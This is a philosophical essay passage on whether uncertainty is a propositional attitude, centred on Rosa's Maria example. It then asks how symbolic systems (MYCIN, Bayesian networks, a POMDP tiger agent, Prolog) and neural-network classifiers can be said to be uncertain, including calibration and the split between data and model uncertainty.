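Curiosity adds to uncertainty an interest in finding out. Rosa holds that curiosity involves uncertainty but that people can be uncertain without being curious. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, links the two more closely. She contrasts mere ignorance with "explicit uncertainty", in which a person has turned their attention to something unknown. She argues that anyone who suspends judgement on a question has put it on a research agenda, and so aims, at least minimally, to answer it. This doesn't require searching. A detective who has run out of leads may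 stop investigating how a thief escaped from a building, yet remain curious and ready for new information.

Rosa seems right to keep uncertainty and curiosity apart, because a person can respond to an answer without wanting one. After a dull trial, a juror may be uncertain whether the defendant did it and be content never to find out. If she happened to hear of a convincing confession, she would still stop treating the matter as open. Friedman replies that people who suspend judgement with no interest in the answer are hard to find, because we rarely keep attitudes to things we don't care about at all. That may well be true, but it explains which attitudes people form, not what the attitudes consist in.

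### The case of Maria

Rosa's main example is Maria, a young student who is learning about the solar system. She knows that it has eight planets but not yet what they are. Her teacher asks, "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" Maria understands every word, and she knows that an answer would have the form "x is the largest planet in the solar system". But she has no concept of Mercury, Jupiter or any other candidate. Set out in steps, the argument is:

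1. Maria is uncertain what the largest planet is.
2. Nobody can have a belief, a credence or any other attitude toward a proposition that they cannot grasp.
3. Maria cannot grasp the propositions that would answer the question, such as the proposition that Jupiter is the largest planet.
4. So her uncertainty does not consist in credences in those answers, or in any other attitudes toward them.
5. It does not consist in an attitude toward some other proposition either.
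6. So some uncertainty is not a propositional attitude.

Maria seems uncertain rather than merely ignorant, because she takes in the question, has no answer and would presumably listen to one. We could not say as much of the man with the plumber. If she had been looking out of the window when the teacher spoke, she would be merely ignorant. It is also hard to deny that having an attitude toward a claim or question requires understanding it. If "Jupiter" means nothing to Maria, she cannot be 10% confident that Jupiter is the largest planet.

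The claim that Maria can grasp none of the answers is too strong. A schoolgirl surely has a concept of the Earth, and even if she hasn't learned that the Earth is a planet, she can entertain the thought that it is the largest one. But the argument only requires that she lack the concepts for many of the answers, as people do in Friedman's example of the earth's core. Suppose Maria has a credence of 1/8 that the Earth is the largest planet. The remaining 7/8 is her credence that the largest planet is something else, which is not a credence in any particular answer.

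More importantly, the argument works only for questions that a person can understand without grasping every possible answer. Anyone who understands "Does this patient have flu?" can grasp both answers, so Maria's case doesn't show whether uncertainty about flu is just a credence.

Yes-or-no questions need other arguments. Raleigh (2021), in *Suspending is Believing*, reports one of Friedman's, which concerns combinations of claims. Suppose that suspending judgement means having a credence near 0.5, and that someone suspends judgement on ten unrelated claims. Their credence that all ten are true should then be

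0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

which is close to certainty that at least one is false. Yet it seems they could reasonably suspend judgement on that as well. This is less persuasive than Maria's case, because someone who really had a credence of 0.5 in each claim would have a good reason to doubt that all ten were true. A defender of credences could also count everything strictly between 0 and 1 as suspension, but then Nora would have suspended judgement on when her train leaves. del Rio (2021), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, argues that every account of suspension in terms of credences faces serious trouble. Some accounts, for example, forbid people to suspend judgement where they clearly may.

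### Could Maria just believe that she doesn't know?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that Maria's uncertainty doesn't consist in an attitude toward some other proposition. An obvious candidate for such an attitude is her belief that she doesn't know what the largest planet is, which she can hold without having a concept of Jupiter.

Rosa replies by pointing to creatures less sophisticated than Maria. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that small children and animals have questioning attitudes, even though the children cannot yet think about what they themselves know and believe, and the animals cannot at all. A dog looking for a ball behind one chair after another may be taking in information about the room but not about itself. Carruthers was mostly concerned with curiosity, but Rosa extends his point to uncertainty. If an animal can be curious without thinking about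 its own knowledge, and curiosity involves uncertainty, then it can also be uncertain without doing so.

*Friedman on suspended judgment* (Masny, 2018) criticises a similar argument of Friedman's. People readily call animals curious, but they also ascribe emotions to robots, so such talk is weak evidence. Small children may also understand more about minds than the argument assumes. In one experiment that Masny cites, 15-month-old infants watched a person who should have had a false belief about where an object was. The infants looked longer when the person searched in the object's real location, which suggests that they expected the person to act on the false belief. Crows and chimpanzees have passed related tests.

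These findings count against the claim that infants and animals cannot represent beliefs. But they don't show that an infant forms a belief about its own ignorance whenever it is unsure where a toy is, as it must if uncertainty is that belief. Masny also objects that simple creatures may be unable to suspend judgement even if they can be curious. Rosa's version avoids this problem because it concerns uncertainty, which curiosity plausibly involves.

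Rosa's argument still has a gap, because no single case in it rules out both a belief about oneself and a spread of credence over answers. The dog's uncertainty could be a spread of credence over places behind the chairs, and Maria's could be a belief about herself. Both would then be propositional attitudes. To close the gap, Rosa needs a case of uncertainty that is neither. A toddler who hears a strange noise and is uncertain what it is might be one, if the toddler has no concept of anything that could have made the noise and no thoughts about what toddlers know.

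Believing that one doesn't know also seems insufficient for suspending judgement. Masny discusses Friedman's example of someone who believes that the climber Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest but admits that the evidence isn't good enough for knowledge. This person believes that they don't know, yet they aren't agnostic. Masny's tentative account avoids this problem by requiring the person to believe, correctly, that they neither believe nor disbelieve that Norgay made it, and to intend to reach a judgement.

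In Raleigh's version, someone who suspends judgement believes that they cannot yet tell, on their evidence, what the answer is, and they hold back from believing any answer for that reason. This excludes a person who realises that they cannot tell but has no opinion only because they got bored with the question.

Raleigh argues that suspending judgment must involve a belief, because evidence can make it rational or irrational. Evidence can't directly make hoping or imagining rational or irrational, and these involve no commitment about how things are. Suspending judgment would involve such a commitment if it included a belief about what one can currently tell.

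A defender of question-directed attitudes can reply that evidence may bear on a state in another way. Friedman observes that it makes little sense to wonder what time a lecture starts while knowing that it starts at noon. Knowing the answer makes it a mistake to keep the question open, whether or not keeping it open involves a belief. Raleigh could fairly ask why this is a mistake in reasoning and not just a waste of effort. For Friedman, knowing the answer to a question conflicts with suspending judgement on it, much as believing a claim conflicts with believing its denial. That describes the conflict well, but it doesn't fully explain how a state with no commitment about the world can conflict with another state.

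Raleigh's account of suspended judgement leaves room for a simpler kind of uncertainty. He allows that a toddler or a dog may be hesitant or uncertain, though he finds it odd to call them agnostic. Rosa and Raleigh could therefore both be right, about different states. Raleigh's account also still requires a thinker to represent questions. To believe that she cannot yet tell what the largest planet is, Maria must understand the question of what the largest planet is, because that question is part of the proposition she believes.

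### Could Maria have credences after all?

Maria might also have credences about the planets under descriptions rather than names. For example, she can grasp the proposition that the planet her teacher has in mind is the largest. Her credence in it is close to 1 because she trusts her teacher, but she is as uncertain as before about which planet is the largest.

Other descriptions work better. Suppose Maria knows that the eight planets are at different distances from the Sun. She could then have a credence of 1/8 that the nearest planet is the largest, 1/8 that the second nearest is, and so on. These eight possibilities are incompatible, her credences in them add up to 1, and she can grasp them all. Even if she has never thought about the distances, a defender of this proposal could say that she has these credences dispositionally, because she would divide her confidence this way if someone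 asked.

These credences are probably not her uncertainty about the teacher's question. Suppose a classmate tells her that the fifth planet from the Sun is the largest. She then puts all her credence in one possibility, but she still cannot give the teacher a name. If the classmate whispers "Jupiter" instead, she can answer the teacher, but her credences about distances stay at 1/8 each. For someone with a telescope, "the fifth planet from the Sun" might be a perfectly good answer, because what counts as an answer depends on the purpose of the question. So we need to know which question Maria has in mind before we can tell which of her credences matter, and that favours Rosa.

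The example also suits this treatment because the number of planets is small and known. A child who wonders why the sky is blue has no comparable list of possible answers. The child may be sure that the explanation is whatever a physicist would say, but this again leaves the question as open as before.

Maria may instead be 95% confident that the largest planet is one she has never heard of, a proposition she can also grasp. She would then be only slightly uncertain about whether she has heard of the planet, yet she has no idea which planet it is. If the teacher confirmed that she had never heard of it, her credence would rise to 1, but she would be hardly any closer to an answer.

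These proposals show that Maria has more propositional attitudes about the planets than the example first suggests, and the spread over eight positions may come close to her state. But none of the proposals works for questions in general. An opponent could use a different reduction for each kind of question, and Rosa has not ruled that out. It is simpler to suppose that Maria has an attitude to the question itself, and that this attitude partly explains how she would divide her credences if someone offered her a list.

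### Consequences for machines

If Rosa is right, having beliefs and credences does not guarantee that a machine can be uncertain in every way that a person can. For example, a diagnostic program that divides its credence among 500 diseases might be able to represent the question "What is wrong with this patient?" only as a choice from that list. Its credences would then add up to 1 even if the patient had a disease that nobody has discovered. A doctor could be uncertain what was wrong with such a patient without having the right answer among the candidates.

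A system without probabilities could also be uncertain. Rosa describes a program that cannot make graded judgements but can store a query it has failed to answer. The program could be uncertain about yes-or-no questions too, even if people's uncertainty about such questions always comes with a credence.

If the reduction succeeds and all uncertainty consists in propositional attitudes, machines might still be uncertain, since they might have those attitudes. The reduction would not imply that uncertainty requires numbers either, because the belief in Raleigh's account is a plain belief with no degree attached. But a program would need the particular beliefs or credences that make up uncertainty. If those were beliefs about what the program itself could tell from its evidence, it would need some capacity for self-monitoring, which is much more than a stored query.

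### What a question-directed state would need

To be uncertain in Maria's way, a system has to represent the question, though not necessarily as a sentence. *Attention, consciousness, and the semantics of questions*, for instance, treats questions as contents that cognitive systems can represent, and explains attention in terms of a question that the perceiver seeks to answer. But something in the system must determine what would count as an answer. Maria, for example, knows that an answer to her question must name a planet. A string of characters ending in a question mark does not determine this by itself, just as the clerk's 0.9 did not make the spreadsheet confident.

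The system must also lack a settled answer, though it may still have an answer stored. Friedman describes someone who knows their keys are in a tennis bag but still spends 20 minutes wondering where they are. She concludes that a person can believe an answer and suspend judgement on the question at the same time, although the two conflict. Raleigh insists that anyone who believes an answer has not suspended judgement. For a machine, it seems reasonable to say that an answer is settled when the system relies on it in reasoning and action. A stored answer that the program never retrieves would then not stop the system from being uncertain.

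Finally, the system must be disposed to treat the question as open. Someone who knows that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari can understand the question of what colour his Ferrari was, and have no answer to it, without being uncertain about the colour. *Rejecting the Question* (Rosa, 2025) calls this rejecting a question, which means treating it as if none of its answers were true. To treat a question as open, a system has to allow that some answer is true, avoid relying on any answer without support, and respond to relevant information. It doesn't have to search for the answer or want to know it. A diagnostic program with an open query about whether a patient has flu could meet this condition by holding back any treatment that assumed an answer, then using the laboratory result to close the query. It would fail the condition if it kept the query on file but prescribed as if the patient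 had flu.

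## Stored probabilities and unanswered queries in symbolic systems

A symbolic program could be uncertain about a diagnosis by storing a degree of confidence that the patient has flu, or by storing whether the patient has flu as an open query. Programmers have long built systems that do one or the other. Because a programmer can point to the formula or number involved, these systems are the simplest cases for testing what a stored item must do to count as uncertainty.

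### Pairs and comparisons

Let p be the claim that a certain patient has flu. Rosa counts a program as at least somewhat uncertain whether p when it outputs or stores a pair ⟨p, r⟩, with r strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the pair has the right effects inside the program. For example, a program that has stored ⟨p, 0.9⟩ should return ⟨not p, 0.1⟩ when asked about the opposite claim, because the two credences must add up to 1. If it returned ⟨not p, 1⟩, it would be certain that the patient doesn't have flu, and so it would not be uncertain whether p.

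If the program replied 0.2, the fault would be smaller. It would break the probability axioms, as people often do, but it would not be certain of either claim. Rosa sets incoherent systems aside for simplicity, so the test doesn't determine how to classify this program.

A program could also store only comparisons instead of numbers, such as Pr(p) > Pr(q), where p is the claim that the patient has flu and q is the claim that the patient has pneumonia. This formula alone doesn't show uncertainty, since a program that was certain of flu could store it too. Rosa therefore requires the program to rank p above some claim, so that its confidence in p isn't zero, and below another, so that its confidence isn't at the maximum.

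Comparisons are less useful than numbers for making decisions. Flu could be more probable than pneumonia whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.2, and a drug with bad side effects might be worth giving only at 0.9. But comparisons may be easier for people to understand. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017) proposes a logic with five grades of belief, from "acceptable" to "certain", partly because laypeople have trouble with raw probabilities. The grades depend on what is more reasonable for an agent to do. For instance, a claim is beyond reasonable doubt if believing it is more reasonable than withholding belief. The logic defines withholding as believing neither the claim nor its negation, but the example of de Gaulle's walk showed that this isn't enough to make an agent uncertain.

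### Explicit and implicit uncertainty

Suppose the program has stored ⟨p, 0.9⟩ for one patient and ⟨q, 0.8⟩ for the claim that a patient in another town has flu, and its model treats the two claims as independent. When asked whether both patients have flu, it calculates 0.9 × 0.8 and returns 0.72. Rosa describes the program as explicitly uncertain about the conjunction after the calculation, because it has produced a formula that expresses the uncertainty. Before that, it was only implicitly uncertain, meaning it could have produced such a formula without new information.

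The result assumes that the two cases are independent. If the patients lived together and might have infected each other, the two credences would imply only that the probability of both having flu is between 0.7 and 0.8. It would be 0.8 if the first patient was certain to have flu whenever the second did, and 0.7 if it was certain that at least one of them had it. A program with no information about how the cases are connected therefore has at most an imprecise credence that both patients have flu, rather than an implicit confidence of 72%.

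A program can also be explicitly uncertain about a question while implicitly having the answer. In Rosa's example, a program has just received a query that it will eventually answer from information it already holds. It is explicitly uncertain until it finishes searching that information.

This seems right for a search that takes a second, but less so for one that could never finish in practice. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and a program that contains the rules needs no new information to work this out. But if the program would have to check more games than any computer could, crediting it with even an implicit answer is strange. The definition needs some limit on time and memory, which would probably have to vary with the purpose of the question.

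### Certainty factors in MYCIN

MYCIN, the medical program on which Rosa's flu example is modeled, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by its developers, the doctors who supplied its rules used phrases such as "lends credence to", so the developers needed a way to represent uncertain inferences. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan described their solution in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975). Each rule has a certainty factor between −1 and 1. Positive factors support the rule's conclusion, negative factors count against it, and a factor of 0 has no effect.

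If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, their combined factor is

x + y − xy.

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore combine to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The first rule raises the combined factor from 0 to 0.6, and the second raises it by half of the remaining 0.4.

These numbers don't behave like probabilities. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that an expert who accepted 0.7 as the strength of the evidence for streptococcus refused to accept 0.3 as the strength of the evidence against it, because the expert thought the observations didn't count against the diagnosis at all. A program built on such judgements shouldn't return 0.3 when someone asks about the opposite claim, so Rosa's test for ⟨p, 0.9⟩ doesn't apply to it.

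Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, emphasises that a certainty factor represents a change in belief and not how strong the resulting belief is. One way to make this exact uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence that supports the hypothesis, the certainty factor is

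CF = (λ − 1) / λ.

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, their ratios multiply to 5. This gives a combined factor of 4/5, or 0.8, the same as in MYCIN.

A likelihood ratio of 5 multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by five, so the resulting probability depends on the starting odds. A hypothesis that starts at 50% rises to about 83%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to about 5%. The same 0.8 is therefore compatible with a diagnosis being likely or very unlikely.

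Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined the factors differently, as the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible. By that definition, a factor of 0.8 takes a hypothesis from 1% to about 80%. For hypotheses that start near zero, the factor is therefore almost the same as the final probability, and the developers later said this led people to confuse the two. But this definition doesn't fit the way MYCIN combined its numbers. Heckerman considers a hypothesis that starts at a probability of 0.4, with one piece of evidence that has a factor of 0.7 and another that has a factor of −0.5. The final probability is 0.41 if the positive evidence is taken first and 0.76 if the negative evidence is taken first, although the order in which laboratory results arrive shouldn't change a diagnosis.

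The factors also reflected more than evidence. MYCIN's developers explain that they gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that can infect burns, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A high factor for *Pseudomonas* could therefore reflect both its likelihood and the danger of missing it. A factor could also include a rule-writer's doubts about the rule.

Small differences between factors had little effect on the therapy MYCIN recommended. In 1979, two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules to coarser scales. With only 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the recommended therapy in one. With only 0, ½ and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three. The developers thought the therapy was stable partly because a single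 drug works against many organisms. The experiment suggests that MYCIN did not depend on the difference between 0.6 and 0.7, so anyone who attributed uncertainty to it should have done so only roughly.

MYCIN's numbers served some of the functions of uncertainty. They changed with the evidence, and they helped determine which lines of inquiry the program pursued, since many rules ignored support of 0.2 or less. But rather than credences, they are better described as a running score of the case for each organism, with some allowance for danger.

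### Updating a Bayesian network

Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) helped to establish a method that keeps track of credences themselves. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, has a node for each uncertain matter, with arrows between nodes that depend directly on each other. The simplest useful network has an arrow from "flu" to "fever". Suppose the programmer enters these probabilities:

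P(flu) = 0.1

P(fever | flu) = 0.9

P(fever | no flu) = 0.2.

Of 1,000 patients, we would expect 100 to have flu, 90 of them with a fever. Of the other 900, we would expect 180 to have a fever. So when the program learns that a patient has a fever, its credence in flu becomes

90 / (90 + 180) = ⅓.

If the patient has no fever, the probability of flu falls to 10/730, or about 0.014. The likelihood ratio for fever is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of about 0.78. On these numbers, a patient with a fever probably doesn't have flu, even though the certainty factor sounds like confidence that they do.

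Networks also handle evidence that bears on a claim indirectly. In a later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992), Heckerman describes a man whose two neighbours, one of them a practical joker, phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. He then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm. The news should make him more confident that the alarm rang and less confident that there was a burglary. Rules with certainty factors get this wrong because they treat the earthquake as evidence that the alarm rang, and the alarm as evidence of a burglary, so the earthquake also counts as evidence of a burglary. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because the news should not affect his belief in a burglary if nobody has reported an alarm.

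With Heckerman's probabilities for a network, the credence in a burglary starts at 0.01%. The two phone calls raise it to about 0.16%, and the news then lowers it to about 0.06%. Without the phone calls, the news leaves it at 0.01%.

The network stores only twelve probabilities, but they determine the probability of all 64 combinations of burglary, earthquake, alarm, newscast and the two calls, so almost all of its uncertainty is implicit until someone asks a question. Its answers depend on the probabilities that the programmer entered and on the choice of arrows. If either is wrong, the program will calculate the wrong credences without indicating an error.

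### Deciding whether to look again

The burglary network revises its credences but doesn't act on them. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra, in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998), describe agents that must act without being able to see the whole of their environment. Such an agent keeps a belief state, which is a list of probabilities for all the states that its environment could be in. After an action a and an observation o, it calculates a new probability for each possible state s′:

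b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

The sum over all earlier states s gives the probability that the environment is in s′ after the action. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the observation in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen for the tiger, losing 1 point each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

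The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, its credence in "left" rises to 0.85. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left once more, the credence becomes

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the credence returns to 0.5. With a credence of p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of

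10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

The expected score from opening the door is −45 points at the start, −6.5 after one sound from the left and about +6.7 after two. An agent with a single action left should open the door only if p is above 0.9, because listening loses only one point. An agent with more actions left may do better to keep listening even when p is above 0.9.

This agent listens because its credences and the payoffs make listening worthwhile, so nobody has to program it to listen when in doubt. Nora's doubts about her train would similarly lead her to look up the time before a job interview. If meeting the tiger lost the agent only 5 points, the same agent with one action left would open a door immediately at a credence of 0.5. Someone who saw only this behaviour might think the agent was sure where the tiger was, when it simply had little to lose. So a failure to check is weak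 evidence that a machine is certain, unless we also know what is at stake for it.

### Open queries and missing facts

One of Rosa's programs is uncertain without using probabilities. It starts from a query such as ?D(a), the question of whether patient a has a certain disease. The program searches its stored facts and rules for a proof of D(a) or of its negation. If it finds neither, it adds the query ?D(a) to its model of the world.

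Many programs answer no when a search fails. In the programming language Prolog, for example, a programmer might enter the rule that anyone with a fever and a cough has flu, and the facts that Ana has a fever and a cough. If the programmer asks whether Ana has flu, the program finds a proof and answers yes. If the programmer asks whether Ben has flu, the program finds no facts about him, so the search fails and it answers no. Computer scientists call this negation as failure, because the program treats "not flu(Ben)" as established when it fails to prove "flu(Ben)".

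The policy makes sense if the program's facts are complete. The closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named in the 1970s, is that any basic statement a database neither contains nor implies is false. An airline's timetable lists all its flights, so a traveller who finds none from Oslo to Lima can conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route. Patient files are rarely complete. If the program also has a rule to discharge anyone who does not have flu, it will discharge Ben even though nobody has taken his temperature.

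Prolog's printed "no" can fairly be read as only "I can't prove it", which is true of Ben and doesn't imply that he is healthy. But the discharge rule works exactly the same way after a failed proof as it would if the program had proved that Ben was free of flu. The program lacks information about Ben, so there is evidential uncertainty about him, but nothing in its reasoning or behaviour corresponds to being unsure about him.

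To change this, the programmer could let the files contain negative facts, such as a laboratory's finding that Ben does not have flu, and require one before discharge. If the program found no proof of flu or of its absence, it could store the query, order a test and search again when the result came in. A programmer could do all of this in Prolog, so the language doesn't prevent uncertainty.

### Are these states only labels?

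In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". Researchers would name part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then come to believe, because of the name, that the program understood something or had a goal. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. We could raise the same doubt about a variable called "probability". The computer only does arithmetic with a number, and perhaps the number is a credence only in the mind of the programmer who named it.

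McDermott's test is a good one, and it gives different results for different programs. If we removed the labels from MYCIN, someone studying its behaviour would find numbers that rose with both the evidence for an organism and the danger it posed, and might well call them priorities. In the tiger agent, they would find some numbers that changed with every sound and others that stayed fixed. The agent combines both when it chooses an action, but only the first set responds to evidence about the tiger. That is a reason to regard the first set as credences and the others as values, whatever the programmer called them.

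The credence of 0.97 cannot exist only in the programmer's mind either. The programmer chose the starting probabilities and the reliability of the agent's hearing, but may have left before the agent heard anything. In that case, the programmer has no reason to be 97% confident that the tiger is on the left.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what the credence is about. "Flu" is a label too, and in a program that receives its facts from a keyboard, only the people who type them connect the symbol to an illness. Ma and Valton, a philosopher and a machine-learning scientist, record a related disagreement between themselves in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023). One says that people in machine learning often treat beliefs as probability distributions, and the other asks what those distributions are about. They adopt a broadly functionalist view of belief and add that little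 in their argument would change if AI systems had only "belief-like states". That view helps explain the number's role more than the symbol's meaning. An agent with its own microphone seems better placed than a program that depends on typed facts, since sounds affect its credences without a person translating them first.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) was more willing than McDermott to attribute beliefs to machines. He held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. For example, when a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, an engineer may find the fault faster by asking whether the system wrongly "believes" that the user has exhausted their quota.

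Like Dennett, McCarthy did not require stored sentences. He proposed that we judge a set of attributed beliefs as a whole. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly with observation, and make the machine's behaviour fairly rational in light of its goals. We should also attribute no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does, which keeps us from attributing any to a stone.

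McCarthy applied these criteria to a thermostat, partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to attribute beliefs to machines. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and changes nothing in between. McCarthy attributed to it just three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He denied that it has any opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

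This account gives no reason to call the thermostat uncertain. When it leaves the heating alone, it believes that the room is OK, rather than doubting whether the room is too hot or too cold. McCarthy's demand for economy also counts against adding any doubts, because the three beliefs already explain everything the thermostat does. The same is true of the Prolog program that discharged Ben, since the plain belief that he does not have flu explains its behaviour. But credences, unlike plain beliefs about where the tiger is, explain why the tiger agent accepts a penalty to listen again after one sound and opens a door after two, and why it would open one sooner if the tiger were less dangerous.

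## Output probabilities and missing knowledge in neural networks

The tiger agent's programmer had to choose its starting probabilities and enter how reliable its hearing was, whereas a neural network computes its probabilities using weights that nobody chose individually. Rosa describes a network that classifies pictures of animals and has one output unit for each kind. If the bear unit has the value 0.2 and the zebra unit 0.1, Rosa would call the network 20% confident that the animal is a bear and 10% confident that it is a zebra. This would be a point-wise realisation of uncertainty, because a single state, the output vector, carries it. Rosa thinks a network can also be uncertain in a distributed way, through its weights and dispositions as a whole, without any single state representing the uncertainty.

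### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Scores of 2 for bear, 1 for zebra and 0 for horse become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results always add up to 1, even for a photograph of a chair. As with the logistic function in the toy flu network, the outputs would look like probabilities with any weights, so only training could give us a reason to treat them as degrees of confidence.

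Developers usually train classifiers with log loss. The loss for each training picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose a network has to decide between bear and zebra, and 70% of the pictures that contain a certain blurry shape show bears. If the network cannot tell these pictures apart and gives "bear" a probability of q for all of them, its average loss is

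−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The average loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 with logarithms to base 2. It is 1 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.99 it is about 2, because the loss is large on the 30% of pictures that show zebras. A loss that only counted mistakes would be the same at q = 0.7 and q = 0.99, since "bear" is the more probable label in both cases.

Log loss is often said to reward honesty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proves that an agent that already has beliefs expects the lowest log loss if it reports exactly the probabilities it believes. But an image classifier may have no belief about a picture apart from its output, so it may have nothing to report honestly. Training only moves the output towards the label frequencies in the training data, though this does make the output depend on evidence, as a functionalist would require of a credence.

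### Overconfidence

The calculation assumed that the network cannot tell the blurry pictures apart, but a large network often can, since no two photographs are exactly alike. If each training picture has a single label, the network can keep lowering its loss by moving that label's probability closer to 1, even if it would be right about only 70% of new pictures of the same kind.

Such a network would be badly calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier, for example, correctly labels 80% of the pictures for which its top probability is 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors. More recent work supports the view that training causes this. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined networks that reconstruct scenes from images and attach a confidence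 to each pixel. When the researchers trained the confidence component until its loss was as low as possible, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) found that image classifiers and language models are better calibrated early in training and gradually become overconfident.

The best-known remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled pictures they kept out of training. The ranking of the animals stays the same, so the network makes as many errors as before.

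An engineer can lower a network's confidence from 67% to 51% by rescaling its outputs, without changing any weights. This might mean that the network's confidence was 51% all along and the engineer only corrected the scale on which we read it, or that the scaled network is a slightly different system with a different credence. If a program then only prints the top-ranked label, nothing in the system's behaviour supports one interpretation over the other.

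Some networks are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They grouped each network's predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The recent ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had an average gap of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had a gap of 0.038. The recent networks had larger gaps because they were underconfident, and temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016.

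Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted and unusual pictures. Confidence generally fell less than accuracy did. The older networks became even more overconfident, but the recent ones often became better calibrated because the shift towards overconfidence offset some of their underconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already described this effect. Temperature scaling could make calibration worse on these pictures. In EVA, a recent network, it increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted pictures, because it had raised the network's confidence to suit clear ones.

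Poor calibration doesn't show that a network lacks credences. People are often overconfident, and we still say they are confident. But people typically become less confident when they notice that a case is unlike anything they have seen before. If a network's top probability hardly falls in such cases, it doesn't respond to one of the usual causes of doubt, which weakens the functionalist argument for treating that probability as a credence.

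### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Data uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and model uncertainty comes from what a network has not learned. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical person who knows exactly how probable each label is for each input. This person would have no model uncertainty but could still have data uncertainty. For example, if 70% of the pictures with a certain blurry shape show bears, they could not be sure whether the next one does. Seeing more pictures of the same kind would not help, but a sharper camera might.

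To measure the two kinds, researchers often train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They call the group an ensemble. They measure the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 if one label has a probability of 1, and 1 bit if two labels have a probability of 0.5 each. The standard decomposition is then

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

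Researchers read the average entropy as data uncertainty and the disagreement as model uncertainty.

Suppose two networks each give a probability that a picture shows a bear. If both output 0.5, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement. If one network outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and the total are the same, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.92 bits or so. An engineer might look for a clearer picture in the first case and collect more training data in the second.

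Several recent papers criticise this method. People often define model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can conflict with the standard measure. Young's example has two kinds of input. For the first kind, each label is a coin flip. For the second, a hidden fact determines the label, and the two possible labels are equally likely. The training data contains only the first kind. Someone predicting a label of the second kind has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the measure counts all of it as model uncertainty because knowing the hidden fact would remove it. A million more examples of the first kind would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example of the second kind would remove it. So whether data can remove a system's uncertainty depends on which data the system gets.

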